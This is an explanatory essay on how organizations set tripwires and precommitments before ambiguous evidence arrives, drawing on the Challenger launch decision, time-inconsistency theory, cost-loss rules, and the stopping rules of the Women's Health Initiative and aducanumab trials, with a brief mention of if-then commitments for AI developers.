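# How organizations commit to tripwires before ambiguous evidence arrives

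## What a tripwire commits an organization to

In risk management, a tripwire is a commitment made in advance to respond in a stated way if an indicator passes a stated threshold. Clinical trials, volcano observatories, public-health agencies and AI developers all use some version of it. Tripwires are hard to apply when the evidence at the threshold can be read two ways, as it could on 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53 °F, because cold might stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. NASA officials replied that the temperature data were inconclusive, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. The shuttle broke up the next day, killing its crew of seven.

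Before the Challenger launch, people agreed on the temperature but disagreed about how much the cold added to the risk. The evidence on that was mixed, and Allan McDonald of Thiokol told the Presidential Commission on the accident that one of the worst leaks past a primary seal had happened at about the highest launch temperature up to then. This is a boundary case, one where informed people can reasonably disagree about whether events have crossed a line.

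A complete tripwire has five parts. The indicator is the quantity or judgement that somebody watches, such as a temperature, a test statistic or an evaluation score. The threshold is the value or description at which the response is required. A named person or body decides whether the indicator has passed the threshold. The response is what the organization must then do. The fifth part is the terms on which the organization may amend or escape the commitment. Thiokol's advice had an indicator, a threshold and a response, but it was given only the night before the launch and included no terms for setting it aside. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the advice.

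The word "tripwire" suggests an automatic response, which most organizations can't deliver. In *The Art of Commitment*, Thomas Schelling, the economist who worked out much of the theory of commitment for the Cold War, describes a threat that goes off either automatically, because somebody has rigged it to, or through an obligation that falls due the moment the enemy crosses the line. An organization's tripwire is nearly always an obligation. Somebody has to read the indicator, concede that it has passed the threshold and provide the resources for the response, usually when all three are unwelcome.

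### Why bind oneself at all

Keeping the freedom to decide later can lead to a worse result, even though whoever decides later will know more. *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), gives the standard argument for this, using the example of a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build. If the government could be relied on to build no levees, nobody would live there. But people know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Each decision is the best one available at the time, yet the flood plain ends up with houses and levees that nobody wanted there.

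The general form needs two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S a social objective on which everyone agrees. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public responds, and x₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁ because people look ahead. A government that decides afresh in the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

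The best plan, seen from the start, has a further term:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

A government's best plan accounts for how later policy affects earlier behavior, such as people building houses on a flood plain because they expect levees. Once the houses exist, that effect no longer enters the calculation, and the government abandons the plan it would have liked to keep, which was not to build levees. Economists call this time inconsistency, and work on it helped Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott win the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

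The later government in the model weighs the whole future and shares its predecessor's goals, but it has no reason to count the effect of its choice on decisions that people have already made. The argument applies to games against people with expectations and not to games against nature, such as planning an evacuation around magma that does not respond to the plan. This limit matters for tripwires because mayors, investors, employees and rival firms respond to one another's plans, and a promise that they expect to see broken will not change what they do.

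A second reason for binding oneself applies even without an audience. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his book *Ulysses Unbound*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2000) separates the reasons for precommitment from the devices that achieve it. His example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), gives passion, changes of preference and time inconsistency as the reasons. The devices are removing an option, making it costlier or slower to reach, and keeping oneself ignorant of it. In a chapter on Elster's theory, the philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007) restates the definition precisely as acting now so that one's later alternatives are a proper subset of those one would otherwise have had. Verbeek adds that Elster recommends such devices because Elster doubts that people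 can choose against their preferences.

By that standard a written policy is a weak commitment device, because it removes no options. At most it makes one less attractive, through embarrassment or legal exposure, and this effect is very small if the organization can rewrite the policy in an afternoon.

Organizations also differ from Ulysses because their members can want different things. Elster came to doubt his earlier account of constitutions as self-binding after his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, objected that politicians only ever want to bind others. Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and he notes that Ulysses also stopped the rowers' ears with wax. A tripwire may likewise be a way for one department to constrain another, or for this year's board to constrain the next. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc 2026), an essay that shares its title with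 Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one now begging for release. In an organization, whoever decides whether the threshold has been passed has to answer that question, and those who want to be released from the commitment can always claim to have better information.

The case for discretion is that a rule may apply in a situation its writers didn't foresee. Milton Friedman's rule for monetary policy, under which the money supply grows by a fixed percentage each year, is the textbook example. If people suddenly want to hold more cash, the rule supplies no more of it, and the economy has to adjust to a shortage that the policy created. The economics blog Uneasy Money, discussing a defense of Friedman by Josh Hendrickson, concedes that a less restrictive rule would do better. Kydland and Prescott partly answer the problem in a footnote,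 where they say a rule can allow for uncertainty if each decision depends on something observable. That works for contingencies somebody thought of, and the rest have to be handled by an escape clause or improvisation.

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky proposed contingent rules for AI called if-then commitments. If an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. His example is a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Three leading AI companies had already published similar frameworks when the paper appeared.

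Much of a tripwire's appeal is political. People who expect the capability next year and people who expect it never can sign the same commitment, since the doubters expect to do little more than the testing. The newsletter Transformer welcomed the idea for this reason and saw enforcement as the open question. A company can promise voluntarily, a law can require companies to write commitments and keep them, or a government can write the commitments itself. Transformer preferred the second option, arguing that companies under competitive pressure ignore promises that nobody makes them keep, and that nobody yet knew enough to set specific thresholds in law.

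### Small steps

A threshold on a slowly moving indicator raises the sorites paradox (from the Greek for heap). One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so by this reasoning a million grains do not make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* lists three conditions that generate the paradox: an ordered series of values, neighbors that differ only slightly, and a word that is true at one end of the series and false at the other. Ground uplift, infections and test scores all meet these conditions once somebody asks whether the situation is "dangerous."

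In one version of the sorites paradox, the forced march, a speaker judges a series of cases one by one, keeps each answer consistent with the last, and ends by denying that a million grains make a heap. A committee that asks every month whether anything important has changed since its last meeting is in the same position. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives a domestic example in what she calls the mañana paradox, where an unpleasant task must be done at some point, but it never matters whether one does it today or tomorrow.

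Philosophers disagree about the solution. Some hold that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it lies. Others hold that some step in the series makes the difference, although this isn't true of any particular step. On either view, a committee can't find the line by looking harder, so somebody has to draw one. The resulting line is precise but arbitrary. When the reading reaches 101, nobody will be able to explain why 101 calls for an evacuation and 99 did not, because the reason for having a line didn't depend on any difference between those two numbers.

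An opponent, if there is one, can choose the size of the steps. Schelling attributes the invention of "salami tactics" to children. A child forbidden to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling explains that this works because most commitments are ambiguous in detail. A commitment does not operate below some level of provocation, and that level is usually unclear, so an intruder can test it with a trespass that he is ready to call an accident. If nobody objects, the trespass becomes a precedent.

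The term "salami tactics" goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of cutting off his rivals "like slices of salami." In Richard Maass's model (*Salami Tactics*, 2021), the defender gives up a slice whenever it expects to lose more by retaliating than it would save in present and future influence. Suppose an aggressor plans to take ten slices, each worth 1 to the defender, and the defender would lose 4 by retaliating. A defender who weighs the slices one at a time gives up all ten and loses 10. A defender who expects all ten from the start, and can stop the series by retaliating, loses only 4. The choice therefore depends on what the defender believes about future slices, which is why, in Maass's account, the aggressor works hard to present each move as limited and legitimate.

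An organization that sets a tripwire decides in advance whether a series of small changes would justify a response, weighing the response against the whole series before it happens. The organization can still excuse small breaches of the threshold one at a time. If it let last quarter's ambiguous reading pass, it has a precedent for letting this quarter's pass too, even when no adversary is testing the limit.

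### How probable the harm must be

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for when to take precautions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, state it using the cost C of acting and the loss L that acting would avoid. If harm has probability p, the average loss from waiting is pL, so one should act when pL exceeds C, which is the same as p exceeding C/L.

Suppose a governor can evacuate a coastal town for $20 million and avoid $200 million of harm if a hurricane hits. C/L is 0.1, so the governor should evacuate when the chance of a hurricane is above 10 percent. At 15 percent, the expected loss from staying put is $30 million, which exceeds the cost of evacuating. At 5 percent, it is only $10 million, and the governor should wait. If evacuation would avert only half of the harm, L falls to $100 million, the critical probability doubles to 0.2, and a 15 percent chance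 no longer justifies evacuating. In the original case, a governor who evacuates at 15 percent will see no hurricane 85 times in 100, but the decision to evacuate was still correct each time. An organization that judges its tripwire by whether the last alarm came true will soon raise the threshold above the level that its own costs justify.

The rule minimizes average loss, which is not everyone's aim. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) works through a month in which a damaging event occurs on average one day in thirty. Each event causes a loss of 1 if the user is unprotected, and each day of protection costs 0.1. Never protecting costs 1 over the month on average, and protecting every day costs 3. A forecasting system of moderate skill does best on average when it raises false alarms on about 8 percent of harmless days. It then misses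 about half of the events, and the average cost is roughly 0.81 by Stephenson's formulas. A user who mainly fears a ruinous month should accept false alarms on about 23 percent of harmless days. The calculation assumes many independent events, but there may be only one event when a tripwire is meant for a catastrophe.

People may also ignore the warning. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate q, the probability that anyone acts on a warning, so that a warning costs qC + (1 − q)pL on average. A low q shrinks the benefit of warning but leaves the break-even point at C/L. The break-even point moves only if each false alarm lowers q for the next warning. In that case, the organization has a reason to wait for a higher probability before warning, and how much higher depends on how fast q falls.

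### The burden of proof

When a reading is near a threshold, the probability that the true value is above the threshold depends on measurement error. Suppose the written threshold is 100 and readings of the indicator have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 103 is 0.3 standard deviations above the threshold, so with no prior information about the true value, there is about a 62 percent chance that it is above 100.

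Two organizations with the same written policy can act at different readings if they differ on the burden of proof, meaning the rule for which way to decide when the evidence is equivocal. One acts only when it is 95 percent sure that the true value exceeds 100, so it needs a reading 1.64 standard deviations above the line, or about 116.4. The other acts unless it is 95 percent sure that the true value is below 100, so it acts from about 83.6. Their effective thresholds, the levels at which they in fact act, are almost 33 points apart. If the indicator climbs two points a month, the second organization acts some sixteen months before the first. Halving the measurement error would halve the gap, which is one practical argument for buying better instruments before anyone needs them.

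Under the cost-loss rule, if crossing 100 means certain harm, waiting for 95 percent certainty that it has been crossed makes sense only when acting costs 95 percent as much as the harm. Acting at 5 percent certainty makes sense when acting costs 5 percent as much. Few organizations that ask for proof would defend the 95 percent ratio if they had to state it.

Measurement scientists make this choice explicitly. The guide on conformity from JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international standards bodies, uses the term "guard band" for the distance between the official limit and the reading that triggers action. In its example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and a police radar has a 2 percent error, so officers who want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding should write a ticket only at a reading of 107 km/h or more. A guard band can also trigger action before the limit is reached.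 Karnofsky suggests such a "buffer" for if-then commitments, which would require safeguards when tests show that the dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present.

Prior beliefs can also lead people to different conclusions from the same reading. Suppose one member of the deciding body thinks, from long experience, that the true value is probably around 80, give or take 10. Combining that belief with the reading of 103 gives an estimate of 91.5 and lowers the chance that the true value exceeds 100 from 62 percent to about 11. A colleague without that experience still puts the chance at 62 percent. Both have read the instrument correctly, and a policy that specifies only the number 100 gives no way to choose between their estimates.

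The Challenger engineers faced an extreme version of this problem. Brian Russell, then a program manager at Thiokol, recalled in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that NASA's officials wanted proof that the O-rings would fail. "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe," he said. The engineers were instead arguing that launching in the cold significantly increased the risk. Because launching risked seven lives and waiting meant a sixth postponement, a cost-loss rule would have called for delay even at a very low probability of failure.

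## The Women's Health Initiative: stopping boundaries and a divided monitoring board

While a large clinical trial runs, a committee reviews the accumulating results every few months. A plan written beforehand sets a stopping boundary, the value of a test statistic at which the committee should consider stopping the trial. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a research program of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), used stopping boundaries in two trials of hormone pills that began in 1993 and enrolled more than 27,000 women past menopause. The same board monitored both trials under almost the same plan. In 2002 the evidence of harm from estrogen plus progestin crossed a boundary, and the board unanimously recommended stopping that trial. In the trial of estrogen alone, no result had crossed a boundary by the winter of 2003–04 and the board could not agree on whether to stop, but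 the NIH stopped the trial anyway.

### Why repeated looks need a stricter test

Researchers usually accept a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. To check this, they calculate a Z-score, which is the difference between the treated and placebo groups divided by the standard error of that difference. A Z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 meets the 5 percent standard.

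That standard assumes a single look at the finished data. If a committee applies it at five evenly spaced looks and stops the first time a result qualifies, a treatment with no effect has about a 14 percent chance of appearing to have one. Five separate trials would have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one such result. The chance is lower for five looks at one trial because each look includes all the earlier data. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, the false-positive rate exceeded 8 percent with two looks and 11 percent with four.

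The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed the same strict boundary every time. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and comes down as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the general formulas, which for five looks, numbered k = 1 to 5, come to:

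Pocock: stop if Z is beyond ±2.41

O'Brien-Fleming: stop if Z is beyond ±2.04 × √(5/k)

The constants 2.41 and 2.04 keep the total chance of a false positive at 5 percent. The p-values below come from the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. Each is the chance of a result at least that extreme at a single look if the treatment does nothing.

| Look | Share of data | Pocock Z | Pocock p | O'Brien-Fleming Z | O'Brien-Fleming p |
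|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.63 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.28 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 2.04 | 0.0417 |

A Z-score of 2.5 at the second look would stop a trial under Pocock's rule but not under O'Brien and Fleming's. A Z-score of 2.2 at the end would be significant under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but not under Pocock's, although it would have passed easily if nobody had looked early. Many clinicians find that hard to accept. According to lecture slides from SISCER, a summer school in statistics at the University of Washington, another reason to distrust early results is that staff may still be learning the protocol, and Pocock himself recommends against his procedure. O'Brien and Fleming's rule also requires only a slightly larger sample. In the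 A/B-testing simulations, one interim look raised the maximum from 500 to at most 519.

Both rules assume that the committee knows in advance how many looks it will take and when. A safety alarm from another study can upset that schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved the problem by treating the 5 percent as a budget. Their spending function α(t) gives the amount the committee may have used once a fraction t of the expected information has arrived, starting from α(0) = 0 and ending at α(1) = 0.05. In a trial that counts cases of disease, t is roughly the share of the expected cases. The statistician sets the boundary at each look so that, if the treatment does nothing, the chance of crossing for the first time at that look is

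α(t now) − α(t at the previous look).

The function α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t) behaves much like Pocock's rule and uses 0.031 of the allowed 0.05 false-positive rate by the halfway point. A function that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's rule uses only 0.003 by then. Suppose a committee using the second function planned its first look at 50 percent, but worrying news arrives at 30 percent. The committee can look immediately. The extra look adds less than 0.0001 to the error used, requires a Z-score of about 3.9, and hardly changes the later boundaries. As *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains, a trial may change the number and timing of its looks midway as long as it specified the spending function beforehand. The 0.05 limit is guaranteed only if nobody adds looks because the result is nearing a boundary. A committee that does so can exceed the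 limit, although usually not by much.

### Who decides

The people running a trial have a stake in it, and doctors who knew the interim results might treat their patients differently. Sponsors of large trials therefore give the results to an independent data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, which reviews them in confidence and makes a recommendation to the sponsor, who then decides. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance describes this arrangement, as does its 2024 draft replacement. The international guideline on good clinical practice, revised in 2025, also has the committee recommend whether to continue, modify or stop a trial.

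The WHI's sponsor was the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH, whose director appointed the board. DeMets was a member. The board was independent, but some NHLBI staff saw the interim comparisons.

Trial statisticians usually call stopping boundaries "guidelines" because each boundary concerns one outcome, while a board has to weigh several, along with new findings from other studies. Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), the WHI statisticians and NHLBI staff who saw the unblinded data, take the view in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* that a formal plan gives the board a fixed reference for judging whether a departure is necessary, without binding it to the plan's methods.

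A plan can also require less proof of harm than of benefit. In the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the boundary for serious adverse events was a Z-score of 2.37 when a quarter of the participants had enrolled. The boundary for benefit was 4.33 when a quarter of the information on effectiveness was available. A Z-score of 3 would therefore have been high enough to consider stopping for harm, but well below the level needed to stop for benefit.

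### Agreeing on the line before seeing the data

The WHI's researchers expected to confirm a benefit when they designed the hormone trials in 1991–92. Observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease, and doctors were already prescribing hormones to prevent it. One trial compared estrogen plus progestin with a placebo in women who had a uterus, and the other compared estrogen alone with a placebo in women who had had a hysterectomy. Both trials were due to run until 2005. Coronary heart disease was the primary outcome, and breast cancer was the harm the researchers most feared.

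The hard problem was what to do if the pills prevented one disease and caused another. Before setting the boundaries, the statisticians wrote hypothetical results for a point when two-thirds of the data would be in, some better than expected and some worse. Each board member marked every scenario as a reason to stop, a reason to continue or too hard to call. Laurence Freedman, Anderson and colleagues described part of this exercise in 1996. Members learned how their colleagues thought and where the board would in effect stop the trial, while no real decision depended on their answers. The statisticians could then fit the boundaries to the board's judgment.

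The answers depended heavily on heart disease and breast cancer. Members did not think a benefit for any other disease alone would justify stopping, so the plan had no boundary for such benefits. Fewer hip fractures, for example, would have surprised nobody and would not have changed what doctors did.

To weigh outcomes against each other, the planners created a global index. It recorded the time until each woman first had any of the monitored events: coronary heart disease, stroke, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), breast cancer, colorectal cancer, hip fracture or death from another cause, plus endometrial cancer in the estrogen-plus-progestin trial. The planners first wanted to weight each disease by its burden, but they could not settle on the weights and counted all the events equally. The index is crude, since it treats a hip fracture like a fatal heart attack. Anderson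 and colleagues think its most important feature was that the planners fixed it in advance, so nobody could choose the diseases after seeing which had increased.

The final plan, which the board approved in early 1998, used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for 15 half-yearly analyses. A discussion of stopping for benefit required the result for heart disease to cross its boundary at the 5 percent level and the global index to cross one at the 10 percent level. A discussion of stopping for harm required the result for any one disease to cross its lower boundary and the global index to have a Z-score below −1. The plan used the looser 10 percent level for harms because the volunteers were healthy.

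That looser standard applied in full only to breast cancer. For the other harms the statisticians used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the outcomes to limit the risk of a false alarm when many are tested. In the spring of 2002 breast cancer, which everybody had expected as a harm in 1991, needed a Z-score of −2.32 to cross its boundary. Stroke, heart disease and pulmonary embolism, which nobody had expected, each needed much stronger evidence, a Z-score of −3.25.

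The planners also assumed that hormones act slowly and that early differences would mostly be noise. Their test statistic gave no weight to an event on the day a woman joined, and full weight only after three years for heart disease or ten years for cancer.

### Two years of warnings below the boundary

In August 1998 results from another trial, the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study, challenged that assumption. The trial had given the same combined pill to women who already had heart disease. It found no overall effect on coronary events after 4.1 years, but a higher risk in the first year. The WHI's interim data suggested the same pattern, and its weighted statistics gave less weight to the early months, when the harm appeared. The board asked for unweighted statistics as well, and every later report included both.

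Anderson and colleagues say that the board turned down other changes, including new definitions of the outcomes to monitor. The case for those changes came mainly from the trial's own results, and a committee that adjusts its tests to fit the results can no longer say how often it will be wrong. The case for the unweighted statistics rested on outside evidence and an ethical duty to watch for harm. For any tripwire, new information from elsewhere is a better reason to amend it than the fact that the indicator is nearing the threshold.

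By early 2000, the increases in heart disease, stroke and pulmonary embolism in the estrogen-plus-progestin trial would each have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level on the unweighted figures, but no disease had crossed its stopping boundary. The global index had crossed its boundary, but under the plan this counted only if a disease had crossed too. The board could stop or continue under the plan, and it chose to continue while informing participants of the risks. In the spring of 2000, and again in 2001, it had the investigators write to the women in both trials about the increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. The investigators gave no figures and explained that the trials were continuing because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

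Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (2007) give the board's own account in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*. They call the heart findings surprising and say that members deliberated for several years over what to recommend. At the average rates later published for the whole trial, the 8,506 women assigned to hormones had roughly forty more heart attacks, strokes and lung clots during the delay between the first letter and the end of May 2002 than they would have had on placebo. They also had about twenty fewer hip fractures and colorectal cancers, which is why the balance looked uncertain.

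### Breast cancer crosses its boundary

In April 2002 the statisticians analyzed the data collected up to the end of February. Negative Z-scores mean harm.

| Outcome | Weighted Z | Unweighted Z | Boundary for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −3.19 | −2.05 | −2.32 |
| Coronary heart disease | −1.23 | −2.09 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | −2.33 | −2.41 | −3.25 |
| Pulmonary embolism | −2.17 | −3.23 | −3.25 |
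| Global index | −1.62 | −2.38 | −1.00 |

The breast cancer statistic had crossed its boundary and the global index also indicated harm, so the results met both conditions for harm. The board's next meeting was about eight weeks away. The statisticians alerted the NHLBI's project officer, planned for a possible stop, and ran an unscheduled analysis with two more months of data to guard against a chance finding. The breast cancer statistic weakened to −2.92, still well past the boundary. On 31 May the board recommended stopping, and the NHLBI's director, who was at the meeting, accepted. The women learned of the decision in July, about three months after the statistic first crossed the boundary.

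Even this clear case depended on decisions made a decade earlier. Without the weighting, the breast cancer statistic would have been −2.05 and would not have crossed its boundary. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports 11 breast cancers on hormones and 17 on placebo in the first year, but 34 and 12 in the fifth. The weighting discounted the early years and emphasized the later excess. The planners had correctly expected cancer to take years to appear, though they were wrong about the heart. Stroke would also have just crossed if the plan had given it the same −2.32 boundary as breast cancer.

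The statistic that the public saw differed from the one that triggered the decision. To keep the results simple, the investigators published an unweighted estimate for breast cancer, with a confidence interval that reached down to no effect. This led critics to question whether the finding was real. Anderson and colleagues concede that showing the planned analysis next to the simple one might have prevented those doubts.

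The table below gives the first published results of both trials. A hazard ratio is the rate of new cases in the hormone group divided by the rate in the placebo group. Its 95 percent confidence interval is in brackets. The other columns show the extra or avoided cases per 10,000 women per year.

| Outcome | Estrogen plus progestin: hazard ratio | Cases per 10,000 | Estrogen alone: hazard ratio | Cases per 10,000 |
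|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | +7 | 0.91 (0.75–1.12) | −5 |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | +8 | 1.39 (1.10–1.77) | +12 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | +8 | 1.34 (0.87–2.06) | +3 |
| Breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | +8 | 0.77 (0.59–1.01) | −7 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | −6 | 1.08 (0.75–1.55) | +1 |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | −5 | 0.61 (0.41–0.91) | −6 |
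| Global index | 1.15 (1.03–1.28) | +19 | 1.01 (0.91–1.12) | +2 |

The risk to any one woman on the combined pill was small. Nineteen extra events per 10,000 women per year is about one additional serious illness or death for every hundred women over five years. That risk was still too high for a pill that healthy women were taking to prevent disease.

### The estrogen-alone trial

The board let the trial of estrogen alone continue in 2002 because no result had crossed a boundary and harms and benefits roughly balanced. By the board's meeting in November 2003, stroke was close to its boundary of −2.79, with a weighted Z-score of −2.54 and an unweighted Z-score of −2.69. The weighted global index was −0.22, far from the −1 that the plan required, because the women on estrogen had fewer hip fractures and, unexpectedly, fewer breast cancers.

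The board reviewed the data again with three more months of results and still could not agree. According to a statement by the acting director of the NHLBI, *NIH Asks Participants in Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Study to Stop Study* (2004), some members wanted the women to stop taking the pills, while others would have let them continue if a letter clearly explained the risk of stroke. Both sides accepted that the women had to be told about the strokes, but they disagreed about whether informed volunteers should keep taking the risk, a question that a stopping boundary cannot settle.

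The NHLBI convened a separate committee to review the results, and on 2 February 2004 the NIH decided to stop, giving three reasons. After almost seven years, estrogen did not seem to raise or lower the risk of heart disease. The extra strokes matched those in the combined-pill trial, and the NIH considered this risk unacceptable for healthy women in a research study. It also thought the remaining months were unlikely to change the results, which trial planners call futility.

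*Effects of Conjugated Equine Estrogen in Postmenopausal Women With Hysterectomy* (Women's Health Initiative Steering Committee, 2004) reports that the stroke figure reached −2.72 in the data up to 29 February, four weeks after the NIH's decision. That crossed the boundary for the next planned analysis, which was −2.69. However, the plan never called for a stop, because it also required the global index to show overall harm, and the final hazard ratio for the index was 1.01.

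The board members disagreed about whether to stop the trial, and either choice was reasonable. The trial was scheduled to end 8 to 13 months later. At the rates in the table, continuing until then would have meant about four to seven more strokes and two or three fewer hip fractures among the 5,310 women assigned to estrogen. It would also have given the researchers a slightly firmer answer on heart disease and breast cancer, but only slightly, because more than half of the women had already stopped taking their pills.

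The boundaries were still useful because they gave the members a common measure of how strong the stroke evidence was, and the global index kept anyone from arguing as if only strokes had changed. But the plan had no rule for a serious harm that was nearly proven and roughly offset by benefits of another kind. The NIH created one when it made its decision, by giving strokes in healthy volunteers more weight than the index did. The index counted a stroke and a hip fracture equally because the planners could not agree on anything better, and the board's split in 2003 reopened the question of how to weigh them, this time with real patients involved.

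A boundary for benefit protects against declaring success too soon, and a sponsor that stops for benefit before reaching it has broken the plan. A boundary for harm limits how much evidence of injury can accumulate before someone must consider stopping. A sponsor that stops sooner gives up knowledge but does not break a promise to the volunteers. The NIH's decision departed in the safer direction, so it is a poor precedent for an organization that wants to keep going after passing a threshold.

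### Does stopping early exaggerate the result?

Boundaries can create their own problem, because trials that stop early often do so when chance has exaggerated the treatment's effect. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule with five looks at the data, the observed effect needed to stop at look k is 5/k times the effect needed at the last look. A trial that stops at the first look must therefore report an effect at least five times the minimum needed at the last, whatever the treatment's true effect.

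In a 2010 paper in *JAMA*, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that had addressed the same questions without stopping early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials of a drug found that it cut deaths by 20 percent, stopped trials of the same drug would typically show a cut of about 43 percent. The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and formal stopping rules did not reduce it.

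Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal, including Janet Wittes, who had chaired the WHI's board. One difficulty is that the completed trials are a selected group too. Imagine a hundred identical trials of a drug that works. Those that happen to overestimate its benefit will stop early, and the rest will on average underestimate it, so the gap between the two groups is larger than the error in either. Combining all hundred trials gives an estimate close to the truth, but excluding the stopped ones makes the drug look less effective than it is. Continuing a trial to get a more precise estimate also raises an ethical problem, because some patients must stay on a treatment that the committee already believes is worse.

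Both sides have a point, and the practical advice is to distrust early stops with few events. Stopping early can exaggerate harms as well as benefits, but in the WHI trials, which stopped for harm, the exaggeration was slight. The WHI investigators' slides, *Hormone Therapy (HT) Trials*, show that the combined pill's hazard ratios fell after the final data came in, from 1.26 to 1.24 for breast cancer, from 1.29 to 1.24 for heart disease and from 1.41 to 1.31 for stroke. For estrogen alone, *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* gives a later figure of 1.35 for stroke, down from 1.39. Each trial had run for more than five years and recorded hundreds of events before it stopped.

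The greater loss from stopping the estrogen-alone trial may have been the evidence it could no longer provide. Among women who joined in their fifties, 16 on estrogen and 29 on placebo developed coronary heart disease (hazard ratio 0.56, confidence interval 0.30 to 1.03). The difference between age groups could have been due to chance, and the Steering Committee acknowledged that a longer trial might have produced stronger evidence on heart disease. Researchers have since developed a "timing hypothesis" that the risks of hormone therapy may be different for women who start it close to menopause. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* traces this hypothesis to subgroup results like these.

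## The aducanumab trials: a futility rule applied and then reversed

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an antibody meant to slow Alzheimer's disease. Interim results had triggered a rule, written in advance, for identifying trials that were unlikely to succeed. Seven months later Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong, that one trial had succeeded, and that it would apply to sell the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aducanumab in 2021 over the objections of its statisticians. When Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, nobody had established whether it worked.

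A futility rule such as Biogen's spares patients the risks of a drug that probably does not help them. In its decision memo, the FDA (2021) reports that scans in the aducanumab trials showed brain swelling in 35 percent of patients on the full dose and 3 percent on placebo, although most had no symptoms. The danger of a futility rule is that it can end the trial of a drug that works. It cannot make a useless drug look effective, because it never allows a sponsor to claim success early.

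### Conditional power

Futility rules usually rely on conditional power, the probability that a trial's final result will be statistically significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Suppose a trial is halfway through and the drug is ahead with a Z-score of 1.5, where positive scores mean benefit. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the scores for the two halves, each calculated separately, the final score is

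Z = (Z₁ + Z₂) / √2.

To finish above 1.96, the trial needs a second-half score above 1.96 × √2 − 1.5, or 1.27. That score will vary around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of exceeding 1.27 depends on the expected value one assumes.

| Assumption about the second half | Expected Z₂ | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works as well as the planners hoped (90 percent power) | 2.29 | 85% |
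| The trend of the first half continues | 1.50 | 59% |
| The effect is the average of this trial's and that of a twin trial with a score of −1.25 | 0.13 | 13% |
| The drug does nothing | 0 | 10% |

With the same data and a 20 percent cutoff, the sponsor would continue under the first two assumptions and stop under the others. Few sponsors disclose which assumption they used. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found 11 trials that reported conditional power, and only two stated the assumption behind it.

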